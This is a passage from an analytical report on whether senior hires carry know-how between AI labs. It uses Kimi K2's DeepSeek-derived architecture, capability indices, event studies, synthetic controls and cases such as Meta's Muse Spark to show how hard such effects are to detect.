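A contributor list can also suggest a transfer that never happened. K2's contributors include Jianlin Su, the lead author of the 2021 paper that introduced rotary position embedding, a way to represent each word's position in a text. Su was at another company when the paper came out. K2 uses the method, but it had been public for four years, and many other language models use it, including those of Moonshot's competitor DeepSeek. So the list and the model alone don't show that Su brought it to Moonshot.

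### A match that needs no hire

Open-weight models let outsiders compare designs directly, but two models can be similar for reasons unrelated to hiring. K2 is a useful negative control because its attention mechanism came from DeepSeek, and this similarity is already known to be explainable without hiring.

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating work as it generates text, a model stores a "key" and a "value", both lists of numbers, for every earlier token. It does so in every layer and for each attention head, one of many units that work in parallel. For long texts, this takes a great deal of memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the information into one short list and derives the keys and values from that. In simplified form:

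c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of a token, c is the compressed list, k and v are the keys and values, and the W's are tables of numbers learned in training. The model stores c instead of k and v. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. The compressed version stores 512 numbers plus 64 for the token's position, about 57 times fewer.

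DeepSeek published the method in May 2024 with its V2 model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described it again that December. In February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) explained how to fit it to any transformer-based language model. Moonshot released K2 on July 12, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, and posted its report on July 28. When K2 came out, the method had been public for 14 months.

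The Kimi report compares the two models. Both divide most of their layers into "experts", of which only a few process any given token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
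| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |

The 61 layers are a clear sign of copying. Nothing about language requires 61 rather than 60 or 64, so two teams working separately would probably not both choose that number. The link is even more explicit in the software. A copy of the settings for a later version, K2.5, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* classifies that version as a "DeepSeek-V3 derivative".

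Moonshot openly acknowledges the copying. Liu writes that the company tested many alternative designs before training K2, and that none beat DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot was already taking risks with Muon and a larger model and did not want to add an unproven architecture, so it inherited DeepSeek's design "wholesale" and adjusted only its dimensions. Liu cites DeepSeek's public report and a public talk as sources. This account is believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate how much it copied from a competitor.

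The differences came from Moonshot's own experiments. Kimi Team found that using 128 attention heads instead of 64 would reduce the model's prediction error on unseen text by only about 0.5 to 1.2%, but would require 83% more computation to run the model on very long texts. Moonshot therefore halved the number of heads to 64.

Moonshot may have employed former DeepSeek staff, and they may have helped with K2, but the similarity between the two companies' models is no evidence of that. K2 could have looked the same if Moonshot had hired nobody. A shared arbitrary detail, such as the number of layers, points to an inside source only if it was secret, and DeepSeek had published this one. This pair is therefore a good first test for any procedure meant to detect hiring effects from similar designs. A procedure that attributes K2's design to a recruit will also produce false positives elsewhere.

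Raschka finds in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's K3 compresses its expert layers in essentially the same way as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model.

### Closed models and AI-written code

Even an open-weight model reveals much more about its architecture than about its training. When Moonshot tested the Muon optimizer on a mid-sized model, some of the model's attention scores rose above 1,000, which can make training fail. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the relevant parameters whenever such a score exceeds 100. Anyone can count the layers in Moonshot's K2, but QK-Clip would be hard to infer from the finished model if Moonshot had not described it. The mixture of training data and the experiments that failed are also hard to infer, and these are the kinds of know-how a recruit is most likely to bring.

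Outsiders can learn even less from closed models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their leading models without giving them the parameters or settings. Outsiders see the answers, price and speed, but very different designs can produce similar answers, and distillation can make one model's answers resemble another's without any shared method. Independent evaluators sometimes see more, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

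Some future models may leave no public trace. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected labs to release them publicly.

Code repositories record a name and a date for each change, or commit, but both can mislead. Programmers can set the date themselves, and companies often upload finished code all at once, without its development history. Another user's copy of a Kimi repository, *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, still credits Liu as a co-author. Such a credit identifies someone who handled the files but doesn't show who thought of the method.

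In principle, an investigator could also look for a recruit's personal habits in code, such as how they name variables or divide a program into parts. This works less well now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. A recruit's program may reflect the AI tool's habits more than the recruit's, so a real transfer is easier to miss. Two labs that use the same tool may also produce similar code without sharing any staff, which creates false matches. The choices a recruit tells the tool to make, such as an unusual constant or a check for a rare failure, are more informative. Outsiders can rarely see either kind of evidence, because the labs keep their important code private unless a court orders them to disclose it.

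### Maps of researchers' careers

Because technical traces are so scarce, another approach is to follow the people. Fletcher and Khan's report maps about 60 prominent individuals and 40 organizations, connected by jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the center, with more arrivals and departures than any other organization. Fletcher and Khan call the movement of key people "a mechanism of knowledge transfer" and trace the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI.

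A map like this can show who worked where and when, and therefore who had an opportunity to carry a method. It can also rule out some explanations, since a person who left before a project began could not have learned about it at work. But it can't show whether knowledge moved with the person, whether the new employer lacked it, or whether the new employer used it. It also covers mainly prominent people, and the person who knows why a training run failed may be a little-known engineer.

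One of the report's main examples is Jared Kaplan, who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. These laws describe how models improve with size, data and computation. Fletcher and Khan write that Kaplan's work became the foundation of Anthropic's scaling strategy. That is plausible, but he and his colleagues had published the laws in January 2020, about a year before Anthropic was founded, so any lab could have used them. Anthropic's advantage was probably the founders' judgment and their unpublished experience of applying the laws, neither of which appears on the map.

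The report is also too quick to conclude that a transfer didn't happen. It argues that xAI never systematically applied the reinforcement-learning experience that its co-founder Igor Babuschkin brought from DeepMind. Yet xAI said it had used reinforcement learning on an unprecedented scale to train Grok 3. That doesn't prove Babuschkin was responsible, but it shows that the lack of a visible trace at a closed lab is weak evidence that no transfer happened.

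Fletcher and Khan suggest that labs sharing a small pool of workers will come to use similar architectures. They first call this a hypothesis, but later treat a narrow range of architectures as a consequence of the network. The map contains no measurements of architecture, so it can't support that conclusion. K2 shows that two labs can converge on similar architectures through publication alone.

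Such errors are easy to make when researchers have moved between most pairs of labs. Ten labs, for example, form 45 pairs. If researchers have moved between 40 of those pairs, a coincidental similarity between two labs picked at random has an 89% chance of being accompanied by a job move that seems to explain it.

### How strong a trace is

The strongest trace is a distinctive method, unpublished at the time of the move, that appears at the hiring lab after the move and at no comparable lab. Two teams are unlikely to invent a distinctive method independently, and a lab can't read about an unpublished one. If the method appears only after the move, the hiring lab probably didn't already have it. If no comparable lab has it, then gossip, shared suppliers and the general progress of the field are less likely sources. When several labs have hired from the same source lab, the useful comparison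 is between labs with and without such recruits.

One can express the strength of a trace as a ratio:

strength = P(trace if a recruit carried the method) / P(trace if nobody did)

For DeepSeek's attention method in K2, the ratio is close to 1, because Moonshot had good reason to use the published design whether or not a recruit brought it. Suppose a hiring lab has a 50% chance of using a secret method if a recruit brought it, but only a 2% chance otherwise. The ratio is then 25. An observer who put the chance of a transfer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then saw the lab use the method should raise the odds to 25 to 4, a probability of about 86%.

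QK-Clip could have produced such a trace if one of the contributors who left Moonshot had joined another lab in the spring of 2025. A transfer would be the most likely explanation if that lab's dated records later showed that it was shrinking the same parameters at the same threshold of 100 before Moonshot described the method, and no other lab was doing so. There is no evidence that this happened.

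DeepSeek's attention method, rotary position embedding and Kaplan's scaling laws all fail the test because they were already public. This is to be expected, because outsiders can trace a method only if someone discloses it. They can recognize a secret transfer only if the source lab eventually reveals the method and the hiring lab reveals that it used that method. If each disclosure happens independently for one transferred method in ten, outsiders can detect only one transfer in a hundred. The lack of strong traces is therefore weak evidence that transfers are rare.

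Even a strong trace of a transferred method doesn't show how much time the transfer saved. But if the source lab later publishes the method, the publication date puts a rough upper limit on the time saved. Suppose the hiring lab starts using a recruit's method in March, the source lab publishes it in July, and a competent team needs two months to adopt it. Without the recruit, the hiring lab could have been using the method by September, so the recruit saved at most about six months. If the lab would have found the method by itself in May, the recruit saved only two months.

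## Release dates and capability scores

The most obvious way to measure how much time a hire saved is to plot the lab's models by release date and score, then compare the models released before and after the hire. If the later models improve faster than the earlier ones, or score well above the earlier trend, the hire may have sped the lab up. Anyone can make this plot from public data, but interpreting it requires a score that is comparable across years, a good idea of which models the recruit could have affected, and an estimate of where the earlier trend was heading. It also requires enough releases to rule out chance, and AI labs don't make many.

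### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test is useful only for a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. A capability index avoids this by combining many tests into one score. Ho and colleagues describe how to build one in a paper that Google DeepMind funded. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which together determine the model's score:

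score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 (estimated capability 2.65) would score 88% and GPT-4o (estimated capability 1.77) would score 33%.

A program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

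A single capability index leaves out some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. A recruit who greatly improved a lab's image models might therefore barely change the lab's score, while a lab could raise its score by training for the kinds of test the index includes.

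Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. If so, a bend in a lab's scores over time may come from the scale rather than from a change at the lab. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can complete grows with its capability score C as e^(3.69C − 4.58), so task length rises faster and faster when C rises steadily. Measuring a lab's position in time avoids much of this problem, because stretching the scale does not change the date on which the leading models first matched a given score.

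### From points to months

A lab's lag is the time between its model's release and the date when the frontier, meaning the best released model from any lab, reached the same score. If the lag falls from six months before a hire to two months afterwards, the lab has gained four months on the frontier.

Because the frontier moves in jumps, there is usually no earlier frontier model with exactly the same score as the model being compared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. One can use the last frontier model below the score, which makes the lag too long, use the first one above it, which makes the lag too short, or fit a smooth line. The choice matters even for a well-tested model such as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on November 24, 2025, and scored 149.9 in a table by Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3-pro had reached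 148.8 in June, 5.5 months earlier, and GPT-5 had reached 150 in August, 3.6 months earlier. A straight line through the record-setting models also gives 3.6 months. The first two methods differ by almost two months, which is not much less than the 2.5 months that Buck estimates inside information is worth.

That line uses the 11 models in the table that set a new record between April 2024 and November 2025. It rises by about 16 points a year, or 1.3 a month. An evaluator has to compare labs at the same stage of their release cycles, because every lab below the frontier line falls another month behind each month between releases. Anthropic was 6.6 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and one month behind just after. A comparison that started just before one release and ended just after another would show a large improvement even if nothing unusual had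 happened.

The scores and dates contain errors too. Gemini 3 Pro's score has an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, equivalent to about five months of frontier progress. The table lists Grok 3's release date as April 9, 2025, but xAI had made the model public on February 17. Using the later date adds seven weeks to xAI's lag, regardless of what its researchers did.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of eight points is nearly seven months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of eight points and four months since January 2026. These averages imply that the frontier rose by roughly 24 points a year over that period. A lab that stayed eight points behind throughout would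 therefore seem to have gained about three months.

### Correcting for computation

A lab's index also rises when it buys more computers. To remove that part, an evaluator needs to know how much a given increase in training computation raises the score. Ho and colleagues model the relationship as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the lab's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so nearly all the difference in capability came from computation. The average value of k was 0.168. With that value, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

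e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This is the source of the sixfold figure, which is uncertain mainly because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

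In 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a lower estimate. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. It used models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so the newer estimate may be higher because it covers a later period, uses a different measure, or both.

For a single lab, the natural test is whether b rises faster after a hire. Suppose a lab's new model gains 0.30 units of capability over its last one, and outsiders believe the lab used three times as much computation. They will attribute 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18, of the gain to computation and the remaining 0.12 to better methods. If the lab actually used the same amount of computation as before, the whole 0.30 came from better methods, and the outsiders' estimate is too low by 0.18. The frontier gains about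 0.55 units a year, so this error equals about four months of progress, easily enough to hide the effect of a recruit.

Outsiders do make mistakes of this kind. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that public estimates of the computation behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many had used far less. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

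If outsiders overestimate the computation behind every model from a lab by the same factor, the error cancels out in a comparison of earlier and later models. A change in that factor distorts the comparison, and this can happen when a lab stops publishing its figures. If observers overestimate how fast a lab's computation grew, they give too little credit to its methods, and so to anyone who might have brought them to the lab. Kaplan thinks better methods account for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

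### When a hire could first have an effect

A researcher who joins a lab in January could affect, at most, the last stages of training for a model released in February. If the recruit needs three months to learn the lab's software and test an idea, and the next large training run takes another three, the first model trained with that idea from the start will complete its run in July. The company then has to refine the model, test it and decide when to release it.

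OpenAI's delays of about seven months with GPT-4 and ten with o1 suggest how much that last decision matters. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so anyone who joined in the autumn of 2022 arrived too late to change its initial training, but a plot of release dates would show them joining months before the company's biggest advance. Buck notes that Anthropic more recently published test results for Claude Mythos only a month after it began using the model internally. But the delays haven't disappeared. 机器之心 reports that the charts Anthropic published in December include internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released.

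An evaluator who treats every release after the hire date as affected will underestimate the recruit's effect. Suppose a recruit speeds a lab up by four months, but the first of the next four models was already finished when the recruit arrived. The average speedup across the four is then three months. An evaluator could leave out everything released in the first six or nine months, but that may discard two or three releases from a lab that makes only a few a year.

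Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons. A lab may rush out an unfinished model because a rival has just announced one, or hold back a finished one because it lacks the computers to serve customers. If a new executive persuades a lab to release models two months after training instead of five, the lag falls by three months, even though the lab reaches each capability no sooner.

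### The event study

An event study compares what happened after a dated event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. For a lab, one can fit a line to its lags before the hire and extend it:

effect of the hire on release i = predicted lag − actual lag

A positive result means the lab was closer to the frontier than expected. The evaluator should also apply the formula to releases before the hire, where the effects should be close to zero. If they aren't, the line was a poor prediction even before the hire.

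The estimated effect of a hire can depend on whether later models are compared with the lab's earlier average or its earlier trend. Suppose a lab's last four models before a hire were 9, 8, 7 and 6 months behind the frontier, and the next four were 5, 4, 3 and 2 months behind. The average lag fell from 7.5 months to 3.5, an apparent gain of four months. But the lab was already gaining a month with each release, and continuing at that rate would have produced the same results, so the estimated effect relative to the trend is zero. xAI had a similar pattern. On Epoch AI's scores and dates, its successive best models from December 2024 to July 2025 were 7, 3 and 1 months behind the frontier line, so a comparison of averages would make any senior hire in that period look successful.

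The event study therefore assumes that the lab's old trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed around the same time. The second assumption is especially hard to defend for a frontier lab, as a dispute about OpenAI's recent progress illustrates.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the right next word a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that word. Loss is in some ways a better measure than a benchmark index, because it doesn't run into a ceiling in the same way and labs can measure it on unreleased models. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later, as Kaplan notes, so it would miss the work of a recruit who specializes in that. Loss also depends on the text being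 predicted, and OpenAI used its own code, so another lab can't directly compare its figures with OpenAI's.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI had hired a famous scientist in late 2025, this change would look like strong evidence that the hire had sped up progress. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, progress had built up gradually but appeared suddenly when the company fixed its training problems and used the computers it already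 had. gw is not certain of this but considers it the default explanation.

Bends at different labs can also have a common cause. The index for the field rose nearly twice as fast after 2024. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't start improving twice as fast until late 2025. Many people attribute that later bend to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, just reached Anthropic a year later. If so, the date of the bend doesn't help to determine whether Anthropic got there through someone who had moved from OpenAI, a published paper, a larger cluster or its own experiments.

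The date of an acceleration is also imprecise. Researchers usually attribute the field's acceleration to reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. But when Ho and colleagues used a program to estimate when progress sped up, the result was April 2024. A five-month error could place an acceleration before the hire that caused it, or after a hire that had nothing to do with it.

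Ho and colleagues also tested how often their method detects an acceleration that didn't happen. On simulated data in which progress doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But on data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. Suppose that one senior hire in five doubles a lab's rate of progress, which is surely generous, and that the method catches every case. Out of 100 hires, it would flag the 20 real cases and about 30 of the other 80, so most of its detections would be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to find possible accelerations to investigate, not to confirm them. A single lab also provides far fewer models to analyze than the whole field does.

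Analysts also have a lot of freedom in how they fit trends. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress with different trend lines and different selections of models, such as only the public ones or only the largest. One version, which combined a sudden jump with a rate of progress 1.63 times higher afterwards, fitted quite well. The distinction matters for a hire because someone who brings a remembered recipe should produce a jump, while someone who makes the whole lab more productive should produce a steeper line. With only three or four releases after the hire, both patterns usually fit.

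### The synthetic control

An evaluator can instead predict a lab's path from other labs rather than its own past. The synthetic control method uses a weighted average of several unaffected cases, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the affected case before the event. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. No other Spanish region resembled it closely enough, so they compared it with a mix of about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid that did.

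For AI labs, one would look for weights w that are zero or more, add up to 1, and make

w₁ × lag of lab 1 + w₂ × lag of lab 2 + …

as close as possible to the hiring lab's lag at each date before the hire. After the hire, the same mix stands in for the missing counterfactual. In the invented example below, the weights are one half each.

| Months behind the frontier | Lab A | Lab B | Half A, half B | Hiring lab |
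|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the hire | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 months before | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 months before | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months after | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The mix suggests that the hiring lab would have been 3.5 months behind. It was only 1.5 months behind, so the estimated acceleration is two months. Unlike the event study, this comparison allows for events, such as a published breakthrough, that affected all three labs about equally.

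The method works badly for the leading lab. A weighted average of labs behind the frontier is also behind it, so no mix could have matched OpenAI while it held the record, as it did for much of 2024 and 2025. The method would work better for a lab in the middle of the group. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, so a mix of American and Chinese labs could at least cover the right range.

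A close match before the hire can also be a coincidence. With six other labs to mix and only four earlier releases to match, an evaluator will often find weights that fit well even if the labs have little in common, and there is no reason to expect those weights to predict how the hiring lab would have scored without the hire. Because labs release models on different days, the evaluator must estimate scores between releases, which adds error. The method also assumes that the hire doesn't affect the other labs, which is rarely true when labs exchange staff.

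### How large an effect the test could find

Whichever comparison one uses, random variation between releases limits what it can detect. Let s be the standard deviation, in months, of a lab's lag from one release to the next, and n the number of releases both before and after the hire. At the same 5% and 80% standards as in the earlier calculation for several hires, the smallest average shift the test can detect is about

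d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

If s is three months, an evaluator with four releases before the hire and four after can detect only a shift of about six months or more. To detect a shift of 2.5 months, the evaluator would need about 23 releases on each side. At one release every four months, that would take more than seven years before the hire and another seven after it.

Epoch AI's scores provide a rough estimate of s to replace the assumed one. Between April 2024 and December 2025, seven labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) released 38 models that were each their lab's best to date. A typical lab's lag behind the frontier line had a standard deviation of 1.8 months. For individual labs, the standard deviation ranged from 1.1 months for Alibaba to 3.1 for xAI, though xAI and Meta each had only three such releases.

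The test is less promising than this suggests, because the formula assumes that releases are independent of each other, and they aren't. A lab that is unusually far ahead with one model tends to be ahead with the next, often because both start from the same pretrained model. Among OpenAI's ten releases, the correlation between one lag and the next was about 0.4. Allowing for this roughly doubles the number of releases needed.

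| Variation in lag | Shift that four releases before and four after can detect | Releases needed on each side to detect 2.5 months | Time on each side at one release every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (illustrative) | 5.9 months | 23 | 7.7 years |
| 1.8 months (from Epoch AI's scores) | 3.6 months | 8 | 2.7 years |
| 1.8 months, with correlated releases | 4.4 months | 17 | 5.7 years |

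Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they assume s is known. If an evaluator had to estimate s from the same eight releases, the smallest detectable shift would be about a fifth larger. With one release before the hire and one after, as in a simple comparison of Meta's models, the smallest detectable shift is about seven months.

The invention of reasoning models illustrates how large a shift of three or four months is. OpenAI's three best models from April to August 2024 were an average of 2.3 months behind the frontier line. The next four, starting with o1-mini that September, were an average of 1.1 months ahead of it, a shift of 3.4 months. The true shift was probably larger, because OpenAI made eight of the 11 models that define the line. Still, comparing four releases before a hire with four after could reliably detect the hire's effect only if it were at least about as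 large as the effect of reasoning models.

Waiting for more releases makes it harder to isolate a hire's effect. If the comparison needs three to six years of a lab's results on each side of the hire, the lab will have hired and lost many other senior researchers in that time and replaced most of its computers.

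## Named hires and teams, 2023 to 2026

The best-known hires of the past few years, if well documented, can suggest effects worth testing, though they can't show how common those effects are. Public release records are too short to reveal an effect of a few months, but a named case adds details that a trend line lacks, such as what the recruits had worked on, when the lab could first have used their ideas, and who credited them with the results.

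### Meta and Muse Spark

Meta's case is the most expensive and the easiest to quantify. In April 2025 the company released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, which were poorly received. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta later admitted it had raised its published scores by testing specialized versions it never released. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, reported that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren signed on the same Friday in late June. Ren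 had helped create several of OpenAI's reasoning models.

On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It scored 52 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compared with 18 for Meta's earlier model Maverick, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. But Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and other labs had adopted reasoning models more than a year earlier. Much of the 34-point jump could therefore come from Meta adopting a publicly known approach late.

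Meta's claim about efficiency is more useful because it concerns only pretraining, the stage before a model learns to reason at length. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and can now match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a scaling law, a curve relating performance to training computation. It then compared how much computation the old and new methods need to reach the same performance.

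Small errors in such a curve matter a great deal. Suppose a model's prediction error falls with training computation C as

error = A × C^(−0.05)

where A is a constant, and the exponent is close to the one that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. A tenfold increase in computation then lowers the error by only 11%. If Meta's curve is off by 3% at Maverick's level of performance, the true gain could be as low as 5.5-fold or as high as 18-fold. With methods improving sixfold a year, that is the difference between 11 and 19 months of progress.

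The result also depends on what Meta counts as Maverick's computation, because it trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model. *Life After Llama* points out that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Meta also had a reason to want a large figure, because it had spent billions of dollars on the new unit.

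Taking the claim as exactly tenfold, one can convert it into months and subtract the elapsed time. The two models are twelve months apart, and Meta says the rebuilding took nine months.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | A tenfold gain equals | Excess over 12 months | Excess over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months | 16 months |

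The excess is how much further Meta's methods advanced than they would have at the field's usual pace. Twelve months is the better baseline, because a team that started in July 2025 could also use whatever the field had learned since April. Choosing between the growth rates is harder, because the sixfold figure also includes improvements made after pretraining and the threefold figure is based on older models.

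Meta could have produced the whole excess by catching up with the field. If methods improve sixfold a year, Llama 4's methods needed to be only three months behind, and the model's reception suggests they were at least that far behind. If methods improve threefold a year, they needed to be 13 months behind, which is less likely but possible. Meta did not need recruits from rivals to catch up, because DeepSeek had already described how it built V3, and Moonshot published its methods for Kimi K2 just as Meta was starting over.

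Meta offers one piece of evidence that it did more than catch up with public methods, its claim that Muse Spark is also significantly more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". Base models have been through pretraining only, and the leading closed labs don't release theirs, so Meta was probably comparing its model with open ones. If the claim is right, the advantage could have come from methods recruits remembered from OpenAI or Google, or from new ideas Meta's researchers had after they arrived.

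Extra computation also explains part of the gain, but indirectly. Meta's measure holds training computation fixed, so a bigger training run would not inflate it. But Meta nearly doubled its capital spending in 2025, and more computers let a team test more ideas in nine months. Data is another explanation, since Meta lists data curation among its three main improvements and had just bought almost half of a data company. If unusually good data accounted for a factor of two beyond the field's normal progress, the remaining fivefold gain would equal 11 months of progress at sixfold a year, which is less than the time that passed. At threefold a year, it would equal 18 months, about six more than the time that passed.

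The recruits' contribution to pretraining is therefore between zero and about a year of progress, depending mainly on the growth rate and on how far behind Llama 4 was. Even a precise figure would combine the effects of dozens of people, new leadership and a reorganization. It would also leave out any help with reasoning, the specialty of some of the people Meta hired.

Meta's later releases don't narrow the range much. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that version 1.1, released in July, still trailed the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on one coding test. Muse Wonder followed in October. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta built it to run personal and professional agents. Meta seems to have jumped forward once and then roughly kept pace. Either a set of methods the hires remembered or a single round of catching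 up would produce that pattern.

### Shazeer's return to Google

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, criticizing it as too cautious about releasing chatbots, and returned in August 2024 through a deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Fast Company wrote that by mid-2024 Google wasn't winning the race to turn language models into products, and that Google made Shazeer one of a very small group guiding Gemini. Google released its first reasoning model in December 2024 and Gemini 3, which was well received, in November 2025.

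Dey and Cai don't say who credits Shazeer with this recovery. But Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were driving the resurgence and that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming". Hassabis had a reason to credit them, since they control his employer. Other factors may also have contributed to the recovery. Google designs its own AI chips, had merged its two main AI groups in 2023, and could follow OpenAI's public example on reasoning.

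If Shazeer sped Google up, he probably did so through skill and reputation, because he had spent three years running a startup and had few recent secrets from OpenAI or Anthropic to bring. The price of the deal therefore shows how much a lab will pay for ability, but is poor evidence for the value of know-how brought from a rival.

### The moves of 2026

Shazeer's move to OpenAI in June 2026 could have transferred much more, because he had just spent nearly two years leading Gemini, but it is too early to judge. If testing an idea takes three months and training takes three more, as in the earlier example, the first model built on his ideas would not be ready for refinement until mid-December. He cannot have had much influence on the basic design of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked above every Google model in November.

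Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold project at DeepMind, said he was joining Anthropic. His colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. All three specialized in predicting protein structures, so a general capability index could miss much of what they contribute. They may also start later than the announcements suggest, because DeepMind reportedly enforces non-compete agreements of six to 12 months on some researchers, who receive their normal salaries while they wait (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). If such an agreement covers any of the three, that person may not have started at Anthropic before December.

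Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced on May 19 that he was joining Anthropic's pretraining team, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). He had left OpenAI in February 2024, so most of what he knew of its methods was over two years old. This makes him close to the comparison case from the first section, a famous researcher without recent secrets from a rival. If Anthropic gained as much from Karpathy as OpenAI gains from Shazeer, skill would be a likelier explanation than secrets for both gains. But two people at two labs are far too few to compare, and Anthropic has had only six months to use Karpathy's ideas.

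### ChatGPT and Inflection

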